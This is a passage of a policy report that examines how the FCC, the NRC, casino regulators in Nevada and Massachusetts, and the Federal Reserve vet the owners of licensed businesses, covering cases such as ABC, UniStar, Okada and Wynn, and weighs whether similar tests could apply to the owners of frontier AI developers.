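ABC and Disney sued the FCC in August, arguing that the order punished them for speech protected by the First Amendment. The FCC denied that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext, according to Law360's *FCC Denies Retaliatory Pretext In ABC License Renewal Probe*. It argued mainly on jurisdiction, saying that ABC had to wait for the review to finish and then take any complaint to the D.C. Circuit.

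On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal district court in Washington, refused to dismiss the suit and ordered the FCC to halt the early review. *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026) reported that the judge found ABC and Disney likely to prove retaliation for programming the administration disliked. *Federal judge blocks FCC from threatening ABC* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) quotes her as writing that this was "not a close case".

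Judge AliKhan answered the FCC's argument about waiting by calling the possible loss of the licences an "existential" penalty and concluding that the proceeding alone could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). Her reasoning matters beyond broadcasting because it implies that a review can do unlawful harm before the regulator has refused anything. RKO would have considered a pending renewal less harmful, but nobody suspected the FCC of pursuing RKO for its programmes.

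The injunction is preliminary, so it applies while the case continues, and the FCC can appeal it. It does not settle whether Disney discriminated against anyone.

### A broad standard in a regulator's hands

Each party accuses the other of abusing the FCC's discretion. In his letter to Markey, Carr complained that the agency under President Biden had failed to renew hundreds of Sinclair's licences after Democratic senators objected to the company's news coverage. He also cited a petition against Fox's television station in Philadelphia.

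The Fox petition was a true character challenge. The Media and Democracy Project, a campaign group, argued in 2023 that Fox was unfit to hold the licence because its cable channel, Fox News, had broadcast false claims about the 2020 election. FCC staff dismissed the petition in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, along with complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Carr became chairman a few days later, and the agency revived the other three complaints but not the Fox petition.

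The group asked the full Commission to review the dismissal and then went to court to force a decision. In October 2026 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to respond, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. In November the FCC asked the court to reject the group's request.

Carr's own statements show how broadly the public-interest standard can be interpreted. Szóka and Cohn quote him as saying in 2019 that the FCC had no "roving mandate to police speech" in the name of the public interest. In 2026 he threatened broadcasters' licences over the content of their news, although Congress had not changed the standard.

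A regulator with this much discretion can also extract promises from a buyer who needs its approval. David Ellison's company Skydance bought Paramount, the owner of CBS, in 2025. Before the FCC approved the transfer, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Neither promise had much to do with whether Ellison was honest or competent. Because Skydance agreed to them, no court considered whether the FCC could have demanded them.

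The FCC has not always favoured the president's allies. In 2018 a Republican-led FCC sent a deal by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster, to a hearing, a decision Trump publicly complained about. The courts also stopped the ABC review, but that took seven months from the original order and required a company with the money and the will to sue its regulator.

A similar test for the owners of frontier AI developers would carry the same risk. The developers' models answer questions about politics, so an administration that disliked the answers could use a review of the owner to pressure the company. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the test, as the FCC did in 1986, to provable facts: lies to the regulator, felony convictions and violations of specific rules. But the regulator would then have to accept an owner with a clean record who answered every question truthfully, even if it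 had good reason to fear what that person would do with the company.

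## Consent to reactor licence transfers since 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies own nuclear reactors, which previously only the government could do. It also set two rules about who the owners could be. The first, section 184, forbids anyone to transfer a reactor licence without the regulator's written consent. In the U.S. Code, the rule covers both voluntary and involuntary transfers, including indirect ones "through transfer of control". A buyer therefore needs consent even to take over a company several levels of ownership above the licence holder.

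The second rule bars the regulator from licensing any entity that it "knows or has reason to believe" is under foreign ownership, control or domination. The Atomic Energy Commission applied both rules until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work.

### What a buyer has to show

A buyer must first show that it can run the plant safely. In 1983 Cintichem wanted to take over a research reactor in New York State that made medical isotopes. It promised to offer jobs to everyone who ran the reactor, so that its technical qualifications would match the seller's.

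The NRC's staff then look at the buyer's finances. A buyer that can't rely on regulated electricity rates has to estimate its operating costs for the next five years and show where the money to cover them will come from. The staff also consider whether a new parent might strip the licence holder of its assets. When ScottishPower acquired the American utility PacifiCorp in 1999, PacifiCorp had to send the NRC a copy of any application to transfer electricity facilities to its parent or an affiliate if they were worth more than a tenth of its utility plant.

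The NRC also reviews the funds for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. A closed reactor earns nothing, so the NRC wants assurance that the money will exist even if the owner fails.

The last step is the foreign control review. The buyer gives the names and citizenship of its directors and principal officers and declares whether foreigners own, control or dominate it. If the staff approve the transfer, they can attach conditions that become part of the licence.

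The steps that apply to an American buyer mostly concern competence and money. Another section of the Act lets the NRC ask about an applicant's character, but the transfer rules list only identity, technical qualifications and financial qualifications. The NRC must also refuse a licence to anyone, American or foreign, if in its opinion granting it would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The NRC could use that standard to stop a dangerous American buyer, but the standard doesn't specify what makes a buyer dangerous.

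### Foreign control without a percentage

Early drafts of the Act would have barred companies with more than 5% foreign ownership. Congress dropped the figure, and in a 1966 case the Atomic Energy Commission had to interpret the wording that remained. A West German research association was to pay a large part of the cost of an experimental reactor, sit on its technical committees and send staff to work on it. A licensing board, which hears disputes over licences, cancelled the construction permit.

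The Commission restored it, holding that foreign control means a relationship in which "the will of one party is subjugated to the will of another". The Germans could not stop the American owners from obeying security rules and had no rights over the nuclear fuel.

The NRC's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999) turned this into a procedure. Like CFIUS, the NRC counts a foreigner's power over the applicant's management or operations as control, even if the foreigner never uses it. If an application gives reason for suspicion, the staff find out who holds more than 5% of the shares, which managers are foreign, and who can appoint or dismiss managers. They also look at the applicant's debts to foreigners, its contracts, and any directors who also sit on the boards of foreign companies.

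AmerGen, a half-British company that wanted to buy American reactors, asked the NRC to set an ownership threshold below which it would presume that a foreign investor had no control. The NRC refused, citing the "perhaps limitless creativity" that goes into corporate structures.

The NRC's 2014 staff paper *Commission Case Law, Agency Case Histories, and FOCD Negation Action Plans* contains the results. FOCD stands for foreign ownership, control or domination.

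| Case | Foreign interest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann-La Roche subsidiary, 1974 | 100% | Staff said they would refuse |
| Babcock & Wilcox, 1982 | 100%, through a Panamanian parent with mostly American shareholders | Approved with conditions |
| Cintichem, 1983 | 100% | Refused, then approved after Congress passed a special exemption |
| AmerGen, 1999 | 50% | Approved with conditions |
| PacifiCorp, 1999 | 100% of a company that held 2.5% of a closed plant | Approved with conditions |
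| Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, 2009 | 49.99% | Approved with conditions |
| South Texas 3 and 4, 2014 | About 10%, plus all the money for the licensing work | Licensing board found no foreign control |

The NRC set no fixed percentage limit on foreign ownership, but in practice it refused consent if a reactor's only licence holder would be wholly foreign-owned, unless the foreign parent's own shareholders were largely American. If foreign ownership was only partial, the outcome depended on how the companies divided up decisions.

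### Negation action plans

A buyer that might fall under foreign control can offer a negation action plan, a set of arrangements that keep the foreign owner out of decisions about nuclear safety and security. It resembles a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but the NRC writes the plan's main terms into the licence.

The plan for Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, which owned five American reactors, is a good example. In 2009 the French state-controlled utility EDF bought 49.99% of the group, and the American company Constellation kept the rest. Each appointed five of the ten directors. Constellation's five had to be US citizens, and one of them was always the chairman, who had the deciding vote if the board deadlocked on safety, security, reliability or the choice of senior executives. The chief executive and the chief nuclear officer also had to be US citizens. A committee of US citizens who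 worked for none of the companies reported to the government on foreign influence.

PacifiCorp gave a board committee exclusive authority over most nuclear matters. Most members had to be independent of the company and its Scottish parent. They served fixed terms, and the company could remove them early only for specific causes. They also had to tell the NRC if any foreigner tried to influence them unduly against the national interest.

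These plans need checking after approval. In 2011 Exelon, another American utility, applied to take Constellation's place as majority owner, and the NRC's staff reviewed the EDF arrangement again. They learned that EDF could appoint the chief financial officer, who was a French EDF employee. A securities filing also described Constellation and EDF as having "joint control". Exelon answered that the phrase applied only to accounting. The NRC approved the deal in 2012 but added requirements for a public annual report on foreign influence and a review of every vote EDF cast on the board.

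### Calvert Cliffs 3

EDF was also trying to build a new reactor, Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland, through UniStar, a joint venture with Constellation. UniStar's subsidiaries had applied for a licence in 2007 and 2008. In November 2010 EDF bought Constellation's half of UniStar and became its sole owner.

UniStar offered a negation action plan under which EDF would appoint all eight directors, but the chairman and two independent directors, all US citizens, would have exclusive authority over nuclear safety, security and reliability. The NRC's staff rejected the plan in April 2011, noting that EDF still owned all of UniStar and could choose the managers of every company between itself and the reactor.

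The case then went to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which ruled against UniStar on 30 August 2012. Its *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012) relied on the word "or" in "owned, controlled, or dominated", which meant that any one of the three was enough to bar a licence. If a plan that removed foreign control could also excuse complete foreign ownership, "owned" would add nothing to the statute. The board therefore did not need to examine UniStar's plan.

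UniStar cited earlier approvals of companies with foreign parents, including PacifiCorp. The board replied that those companies had held only 2.5% and 9.9% of the plants. It gave UniStar 60 days to find an American partner. UniStar found none, and the board closed the case in November.

On 11 March 2013 the commissioners declined to review the ruling. Their *Memorandum and Order* did not decide whether the board had read the statute correctly. They wrote that UniStar's real complaint was about the NRC's general policy, and that a single licence application was the wrong place to change it. They told the staff to review the policy separately and left UniStar free to return with a partner.

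EDF never built the reactor. The law firm K&L Gates, in *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026), attributes the cancellation to the ownership rule. That is only part of the explanation, because UniStar had told the licensing board that worsening power markets had damaged the project's prospects. An American partner would have solved the legal problem, but UniStar searched for about two years without finding one.

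### Acquisitions the NRC missed

In 2000 Autoliv, a Swedish maker of car safety equipment, bought Aerotest, the owner of a small research reactor, without asking for the NRC's consent. NRC staff told Autoliv to sell in 2003, but Autoliv failed to do so. It took the NRC until July 2013 to refuse to renew the licence and order Aerotest to stop operating the reactor.

Foreign ownership can also build up without any single buyer taking control. The three Yankee companies in New England, each owned by several utilities, had closed their reactors but still stored spent fuel. British, Spanish and Canadian groups bought some of those utilities. When the NRC's staff added up the stakes while reviewing an unrelated merger, they found that foreigners indirectly owned 74% of Maine Yankee. The NRC issued notices of violation in 2012. A year later it in effect withdrew its objection by granting an exemption,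 on the ground that the statute covers reactors and not fuel stores.

The consent rule works only if the buyer knows the law and applies for consent, or the regulator keeps checking who owns the licence holder's owners.

### The ADVANCE Act and the rules of 2026

The policy review that the commissioners ordered in 2013 moved slowly. According to the industry's trade association, NEI (2016), they told the staff in May 2015 to write graded criteria that would tie the strictness of a negation action plan to the degree of foreign control. The staff published a draft in 2016, which had still not been made final in April 2026.

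The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lifts the ban on foreign ownership, control or domination of reactors for owners from friendly countries. The NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 of these countries: India and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, except Turkey, whose defence procurement agency was under American sanctions when the Act passed. The exception covers the governments of those countries as well as their companies and citizens. The NRC's rule took effect on 7 July 2026 (NRC, 2026).

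EDF could now own Calvert Cliffs 3 outright if the NRC found that this would not harm security or public health. The old ban still applies to owners from other countries, such as China and Russia. It also applies to all foreign owners of production facilities, such as plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel.

The security finding therefore matters much more than before. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports the change, points out in *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* that the NRC has never published a method for making this finding. Applicants don't know how much their home country counts or what evidence they need. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the rule leaves open how the NRC will treat ownership structures that include investors from unlisted countries. A Luxembourg company with a Gulf fund as an investor would be a hard case,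 since the exception can depend on where a company is incorporated.

More changes may follow. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, and by early July 2026 the agency had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

### What would take the place of the reactor

The NRC can refuse a buyer because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. No American law requires a licence to train or run a frontier AI model, so a regulator has no licence transfer to refuse. To create a similar power over AI developers, Congress would first have to decide what the licence was for.

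A data centre is the closest physical match to a reactor, but AI developers often rent theirs, so under a rule attached to the building, regulators would often vet the landlord instead of the developer. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, and these are more like nuclear fuel. The NRC's *Inalienability of licenses* prohibits transferring a licence to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, or control of that licence, without written consent. Until 1964 the government also kept legal title to such material inside private reactors.

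Congress could follow this pattern by requiring a licence to hold the weights of any model above a set size, perhaps the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. The developer would need consent before giving the weights to another company, and a buyer would need consent before taking over the developer.

But model weights are a poor thing to attach a licence to. Someone can copy them and leave the original in place, so a stock check that would reveal missing plutonium would find nothing wrong. If a developer publishes its weights, no transfer is left to control. Weights also lose their value within a year or two as better models appear, while the ability to train the next model stays with the company's researchers, methods and computing power.

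A better equivalent would be permission for a particular company to train and run models above the threshold, on conditions that include protecting the weights. This would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating the firm. The MONITOR Act's proposed licence for releasing a model is fairly close to this, and Congress could add a clause like section 184 so that the licence could not pass to a new controller without consent.

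Such a licence would have a clear advantage over a rule triggered only by purchases, because a founder would have to qualify when the company first applied. But if the test were the NRC's, most founders of frontier developers could easily show that they had the technical skill and money. The regulator could refuse them only on the security finding, and if it had no published method for making that finding, it would have the same dangerous discretion as the FCC has under its public-interest standard.

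Negation action plans would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. At the five Constellation reactors, an American co-owner had half the board seats and its own reasons to restrain EDF. At UniStar, EDF would have appointed the directors who were supposed to restrain it, and a founder with most of the votes at an AI developer would do the same. Fixed terms, protection from dismissal and a duty to report to the regulator, as at PacifiCorp, would help somewhat. But the NRC accepted those safeguards for a small share of a dismantled plant, which is weak evidence that they would restrain someone who controlled a whole company.

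The plan would also have to cover different decisions. The reactor plans could list the safety issues fairly exactly: complying with NRC orders, preventing a release of radioactive material, and shutting the plant down safely after an accident. An AI developer's owner could do harm without causing an accident, for example by giving a political ally private access to the strongest model. To prevent that, a committee would need authority over who gets access and on what terms, which is a large part of running the business.

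## Casino owners and continuing suitability, from the 1950s to the Wynn Resorts cases

Nevada requires casino owners to remain fit for as long as they own the casino and can review their fitness at any time, whereas the NRC examines a reactor's owner mainly when a licence is transferred.

Nevada legalised casino gambling in 1931. By the late 1940s organised criminals owned or had secretly financed several Las Vegas casinos, often behind a licence holder with a clean record. A US Senate committee led by Estes Kefauver investigated organised crime in 1950 and 1951 and criticised Nevada's lax licensing. State politicians feared that Congress would tax the casinos out of business. In 1955 the legislature created the Gaming Control Board to investigate owners, and in 1959 it added the Nevada Gaming Commission, which makes the final decisions. The regulators' powers still rest on the 1955 act,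 according to the legislative history printed with *NRS 463.140* in the Nevada Revised Statutes.

Nevada at first required every shareholder in a casino company to have a licence, which made it impractical for a company with thousands of shareholders to own a casino. In the late 1960s the state began allowing listed companies to own casinos and limited routine vetting to their larger shareholders and senior people.

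### Who has to qualify

For a listed company, the requirements depend on the size of a stake and what its holder intends to do with it. *NRS 463.643* in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2025) and the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 16, Publicly Traded Corporations and Public Offerings of Securities* (2026) set these requirements.

| Position in a listed casino company | What Nevada requires |
|---|---|
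| Any shares or debt, even without votes | Nothing automatic, but the Commission may order the holder to apply for a suitability finding |
| Any voting shares, if the holder intends to influence the company | Notice within two days and an application within another 30, with exceptions for pension plans |
| More than 5% of a class of voting shares | Notice to the Commission after reporting the stake to the SEC |
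| More than 10% of a class of voting shares | An application within 30 days, or a sale down to 10% |
| Control, by shares, contract or other means | The Commission's approval in advance |

Institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, can ask for a waiver of the 10% rule if they hold no more than 25% and only for investment. The investor must commit under oath to staying passive, which means it may vote on everything put to shareholders but may not try to change the company's management or policies. If it changes its mind, it has two business days to tell the Board. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Adopted Amendments to Regulation 16* (2010) raised the ceiling from 15% to 25%. Massachusetts, which legalised casinos in 2011, sets the ceiling at 15% in *Section 14* of its gaming law (Massachusetts General Court).

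Only the rule in the last row of the table depends on someone acquiring control. The 10% rule applies no matter when shareholders got their shares, so a founder who has held stock since the company began must qualify just as a buyer must. The Commission can also require anyone with significant influence over the company to qualify, even someone who owns no shares. The chair of the board, the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of technology normally have to qualify. They can start work before the Commission has examined them, unless they arrive as part of a takeover.

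### What the applicant has to prove

Section 463.170 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires applicants to satisfy the Commission that they are people of "good character, honesty and integrity". The Commission considers whether their criminal record, reputation, habits or associations threaten the public interest or the control of gambling. Anyone seeking a licence to run a casino must also show that they are competent and that their financing comes from a suitable source. The Commission can declare a lender unsuitable too, which matters because criminals used loans to hide their involvement in casinos.

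A casino applicant in Nevada bears the burden of proof and fails if the Nevada Commission is left in doubt, whereas a federal bank agency has to give a reason for refusing a buyer. Applicants also pay for their own investigation and deposit the expected cost in advance, so even a small regulator can afford to investigate a billionaire.

Under *§ 463.1405* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2025), the Board must keep observing owners after the Commission approves them, and the Commission may revoke a finding of suitability "for any cause" it considers reasonable. That gives the Commission at least as much discretion as the FCC has under its public-interest standard. Casino regulators have probably been less tempted than the FCC to abuse that discretion for political ends, because casinos don't publish news.

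A person the Commission finds unsuitable must give up all shares and debt in the company by a deadline. In the meantime, the company may not pay them dividends or count their votes. It must use every lawful means to make them give up their voting shares, including, if necessary, buying the shares immediately for cash at fair market value.

A company can't normally force a shareholder to sell, so casino companies write a redemption clause into their charters. *Section 116.11* of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations requires every casino licensee to have an approved way of redeeming or divesting an owner's shares after the owner is found unsuitable.

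### Founders turned away in New Jersey

New Jersey's casino regulators showed in the early 1980s that they would reject a company's founder. Wynn Resorts (2019) described three of their cases in a submission to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, to argue that a company could remain suitable after its founder was gone.

In 1980 the regulators found Clifford and Stuart Perlman, the co-founders of the company behind Caesars, unsuitable. They let the company save its application by removing the brothers, which it did. In 1981 they rejected William O'Donnell, the chairman of Bally, but cleared the other 22 people they had examined. The regulators reasoned that a corporation has no moral character apart from the people who direct it, so it can "remove a stain" by removing the person responsible.

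Hugh Hefner owned about 66% of the common stock of Playboy Enterprises, which had applied for a casino licence in partnership with a company called Elsinore. In 1982 neither Hefner nor Playboy got the four commissioners' votes that each needed. The regulators licensed the casino on condition that Hefner and Playboy leave the business.

Playboy could hardly have removed an unwilling majority shareholder. When a founder has that much power, as some AI founders do, the regulator may have to exclude the whole company. Excluding Playboy was practical in Atlantic City because Elsinore could run the casino.

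### Kazuo Okada and the redemption of 2012

Kazuo Okada, a Japanese manufacturer of gambling machines, was an early backer of Wynn Resorts, which Steve Wynn founded. By 2012 Okada's company Aruze USA held 24.5 million Wynn Resorts shares. Steve Wynn held 10.0 million and his former wife, Elaine Wynn, held 9.8 million, according to Aruze USA's *Amendment No. 7 to Schedule 13D*, a securities filing. Aruze therefore owned about 19.6% of the company and Steve Wynn about 8%. Nevada had found Aruze's parent company, later called Universal Entertainment, suitable as a controlling shareholder in 2005, according to an order of the Nevada Gaming Commission (2018).

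By then Wynn and Okada had fallen out. Okada was developing a casino in Manila and had opposed Wynn Resorts' $135 million donation to the University of Macau. In January 2012 he sued for access to the company's records.

The board had hired former FBI director Louis Freeh's firm to investigate Okada. The firm reported numerous apparent violations of American anti-corruption law, according to Wynn Resorts (2012). The allegations mainly concerned payments and hospitality for gambling officials from the Philippines. Okada denied wrongdoing.

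On 18 February 2012 the Wynn Resorts board declared Okada, Universal and Aruze "unsuitable" under the company's articles of incorporation, and it redeemed all of Aruze's shares that day. Nevada's regulators had not withdrawn their own finding of suitability, and the company notified the regulators three days later.

Wynn Resorts paid with a ten-year promissory note for $1.9 billion, roughly 30% less than the shares' market price. It justified the discount by citing a shareholders' agreement that restricted most of the shares. Under Nevada's rule for people whom the Commission has found unsuitable, Aruze could have expected cash at fair market value. The company's charter instead let the board make the finding itself and pay over ten years.

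The redemption also increased the other shareholders' percentages. It left 100.5 million shares, according to the company's annual report for 2011, so Steve Wynn's stake rose from 8% to 10% without him buying any.

Wynn Resorts sued Okada the next day, and Okada's companies countersued to undo the redemption. In 2017 the Nevada Supreme Court ruled that judges could examine whether the directors had informed themselves and acted in good faith, but not whether their decision was reasonable in substance. The ruling left the judgment about Okada's fitness largely to directors who had been in conflict with him.

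Wynn Resorts settled with Universal and Aruze in March 2018 for $2.4 billion, which it described as the face value of the note plus interest. By then Universal had removed Okada as its chairman. Aruze's old shares would have been worth more than $4 billion at the prices Steve Wynn received for his stock that month.

No court decided whether Okada was unsuitable. Freeh's findings may have been sound, and a casino company that keeps a corrupt shareholder puts its licences at risk. But the clause let a board led by one large shareholder expel a larger one, on terms the board chose, before any regulator had considered the evidence. A safer clause would take effect only after a regulator's finding and would require payment in cash at an independently set price. The resulting delay could be serious if the shareholder was dangerous.

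### The allegations against Steve Wynn

In 2005 a manicurist at Steve Wynn's Las Vegas casino alleged that he had raped her and that she had become pregnant. Wynn denied it and paid $7.5 million to settle. Wynn Resorts never investigated the allegation, according to WBUR's *Wynn Resorts Concealed Alleged Sexual Misconduct By Steve Wynn, Investigation Finds* (2019).

Massachusetts investigators examined Wynn in 2013, before his company won the licence for a casino near Boston, but did not discover the settlement. Karen Wells, the state's head of casino investigations, explained why at the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *234 Public Hearing* (2018). The agreement was private and nobody had filed a lawsuit, so there were no court records. Lawyers had advised the company not to disclose it. Wells also said casino investigators traditionally looked for criminal records, links to organised crime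 and financial trouble.

On 26 January 2018, the Wall Street Journal published allegations of sexual misconduct by Wynn over decades. Massachusetts opened a review at once, and Nevada's regulators followed within days. Wynn continued to deny the allegations but resigned as chairman and chief executive on 6 February. By early April, he had sold all his shares, about 12% of the company.

Wynn left before any regulator had ruled on him. The licences gave the board a strong reason to part with him, and his stake was too small for him to stop it. But the bad publicity might have been enough by itself, so it is hard to say how much the suitability test contributed.

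After the sale, Massachusetts had to decide whether it still needed to vet Wynn. He no longer owned shares, but he could vote at the company's meeting in May because he had owned stock in March, when the company set the list of voters. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC issues written decision regarding Stephen A. Wynn's Status* (2018) says that he would no longer have to qualify once the company proved he hadn't voted. The Commission therefore never ruled on his fitness.

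### The fines of 2019 and the settlement of 2023

Both states then turned to the company. Nevada also pursued Wynn himself.

| Date | Who paid | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Wynn Resorts, to Nevada | $20 million | Executives failed to investigate allegations over 11 years |
| April 2019 | Wynn Resorts, to Massachusetts | $35 million | Failure to investigate allegations and to report them to the regulator |
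| April 2019 | Matthew Maddox, the new chief executive, to Massachusetts | $500,000 | Failure to require an investigation of a spa employee's complaint |
| July 2023 | Steve Wynn, to Nevada | $10 million | Settlement without an admission of wrongdoing |

Nevada's Board said in a complaint that at least seven former executives had known of allegations against Wynn and failed to investigate (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Wynn Resorts admits wrongdoing, Nevada regulators find more sexual misconduct allegations*, 2019). According to PBS, the company acknowledged that executives and board members had ignored complaints, including the manicurist's. The company neither admitted nor denied that Wynn had harassed flight attendants.

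The Massachusetts investigators examined how the company had responded to the allegations against Wynn, not whether the allegations were true. They found that some executives, helped by outside lawyers, had worked to conceal the allegations. They wrote that this secrecy made it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" for regulators to detect the problem by their usual methods. Wynn refused to give them a sworn interview. CommonWealth Beacon (2019) reported that he reached six settlements with accusers after the Journal's article, and that the investigators warned that people who broke the terms might face large damages claims.

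The Massachusetts Gaming Commission nevertheless found the company suitable. Its *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts* (2019) criticised a "pervasive culture of non-disclosure" but credited the company with replacing its leaders and policies. The commission appointed an independent monitor at the company's expense and required the company to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate for the 15-year licence term. A majority of commissioners let Maddox stay, reasoning that his failings bore mainly "on his competence, not his suitability", according to Bisnow.

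The New Jersey reasoning offered a case for leniency, since the people most responsible had left. But the company's $2.6 billion casino was also nearly finished and due to employ 5,800 people. Taking away the licence would have put those jobs in doubt, whereas WGBH (2019) calculated that the $35 million fine was less than two days of the company's revenue. A regulator that has allowed a company to become this important may find that its strongest penalty would do too much harm to use.

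Nevada filed a complaint against Wynn personally in October 2019. He argued that the state had no authority over someone who had left the industry. A judge agreed in 2020, but the Nevada Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2022 because Wynn had gone to court too early. Wynn settled in 2023, 18 years after the manicurist's complaint. Under the settlement Wynn, then 81, also agreed to stay out of Nevada's casino business. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer for the state said at the hearing that the Board had found evidence of sexual conduct by Wynn involving "some subordinate female employees".

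### A suitability test for AI developers

Under a licence like the NRC's, the founder of a frontier AI developer would have to qualify only once, at the start. A rule modelled on casino regulation would also let the regulator re-examine the founder whenever evidence emerged. Bank regulators can remove insiders too, but they generally have to prove misconduct or a similar ground, whereas a casino owner has to prove fitness.

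Suitability investigations are weakest at gathering evidence. Nevada designed its investigations to find criminals and hidden money, and similar checks in Massachusetts missed a private settlement. They would be no better at finding a founder's private plan to misuse a powerful model. Investigators would need information from inside the company, so the law would have to require executives to report serious misconduct by a controller, protect employees who reported it, and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep witnesses from the regulator. These rules might still fail, because the Wynn executives who kept quiet already had a legal duty to be truthful with regulators.

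If a government had Nevada's power to revoke a finding of suitability for any reasonable cause, and could use it against the owners of AI developers, the power would invite the same political pressure as the FCC's public-interest standard. The government could also act at any time, without waiting for a license to come up for renewal. Narrower grounds for revocation, like those the FCC adopted in 1986, would reduce that danger but give a founder more room to contest the decision.

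## Federal Reserve review of people who buy banks, from 1956 to today

American bank regulators do most of their vetting before a buyer takes control, whereas casino regulators can reopen the question of an owner's fitness at any time. Two statutes govern the bank vetting, one for companies and one for individuals, which Congress passed 22 years later.

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 requires a company to get the Federal Reserve's approval before it takes control of a bank. The Fed then supervises the company and limits its other businesses. An individual could still buy a bank, or a chain of them, without any federal review. The lawyers Greenlee and Knestout (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Control of a State Member Bank, Bank Holding Company* that Congress worried more about corporate owners because a corporation can hold a bank forever.

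From 1964 a bank's president had to report a change of control, but regulators had no power to stop one. In the 1970s, speculators in Texas took advantage of this by buying banks with little or no money down and exploiting them for personal gain. Citizens State Bank of Carrizo Springs collapsed after a series of quick sales. A House report described people trading banks "like used cars". Congress also had in mind Franklin National Bank, which failed in 1974, soon after the Italian financier Michele Sindona took control of it.

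The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 closed the gap by covering any person, including a company, unless the 1956 Act or the bank merger law already covers the deal. Congress thought the 1956 Act was too strict for individuals, so it made the 1978 Act more lenient.

| | Bank Holding Company Act (1956) | Change in Bank Control Act (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical buyer | A company taking control of a bank | An individual, a family, or a company outside the 1956 Act |
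| What the buyer needs | Approval | No objection before the deadline |
| Limits on the owner's other businesses | Yes | No |
| Continuing supervision of the owner | Yes | No |

The two Acts also define control differently, and the Fed rewrote its rules for the 1956 Act in 2020.

Three agencies review purchases under the 1978 Act. The Fed covers bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers the remaining state-chartered banks.

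### How a notice works

A buyer must file a notice before acquiring 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares, or the power to direct its management or policies. The Federal Reserve's *Change in Bank Control*, a 1979 policy statement, adds a presumption of control at 10% if the bank has securities registered with the SEC or if the buyer would become the largest shareholder. The buyer can try to rebut this presumption.

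People acting in concert must add their stakes together. The Fed often clears a family as a named group, so a cousin who later buys shares may have to file as a new member of that group.

The buyer's biographical report covers education, jobs, professional licences, business ties and legal proceedings. The statute calls for five years of financial statements, but the Fed normally accepts a current statement from an individual and reserves the right to ask for the rest. The Fed also asks where the purchase money comes from, which helps it find out whether the buyer is acting for somebody else.

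The Fed checks names with other agencies and sends some buyers' fingerprints to the FBI. Since 1986 the law has required federal banking agencies to independently verify the buyer's information and write a report on their investigation.

The buyer must also announce the purchase in a local newspaper, and the public has 20 days to comment. The Fed can waive the announcement if publishing it would seriously threaten the bank's safety. Neither commenters nor the target bank can demand a hearing or appeal the decision.

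The Fed has 60 days to object, starting when it accepts the notice as complete enough to process. It can take another 30 days at its discretion, then extend the review twice more, by up to 45 days each time, on specific grounds such as missing information or a buyer who doesn't cooperate. The longest possible review is therefore 180 days, unless the buyer asks for a pause. If the Fed has not objected by the deadline, the buyer can go ahead. The Federal Reserve's *Banking Applications Semiannual Report* (2025) gives the median time for community banks as 58 days in 2024.

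An agency can't avoid the deadline simply by calling a notice incomplete. *Court Rules FDIC May Not Refuse to Consider Change in Bank Control*, a note by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes a case in which the FDIC tried this. The court held that the FDIC had made the deadline meaningless and had deprived the buyer of judicial review.

Some changes of control need no advance notice. Someone who inherits a bank can inform the Fed up to 90 days later. Shareholders can collect proxies (other shareholders' permission to cast their votes) for a single meeting and use them to remove the bank's management without filing a notice. Anyone who already controlled a bank on 9 March 1979 was exempt from the new test and could keep or increase that control without a notice.

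### Grounds for refusal

The Fed rarely refuses a buyer. Greenlee and Knestout collected its refusal letters, which show what counts in practice.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Buyer's finances | First Coleman Bancshares, Texas, 1991: the buyer was unemployed and had financed the whole stake with debt |
| Competence and experience | Sun Belt Bancshares, Texas, 1990: the buyers had little or no experience of running a bank and had already led this one into business it was ill-equipped to handle |
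| Integrity | Waubun Bancshares, Minnesota, 1993: police had two outstanding warrants for the buyer's arrest |
| Missing information | First Western Bank, Florida, 1999: the buyers did not document where their money came from |

The agency can also refuse if the purchase would create a monopoly, or would reduce competition without an outweighing benefit to the community. It can refuse, too, if the bank's prospects are poor or the purchase would harm the deposit insurance fund. Instead of refusing, the Fed can ask for commitments, such as a promise to put more capital into the bank or not to borrow from it.

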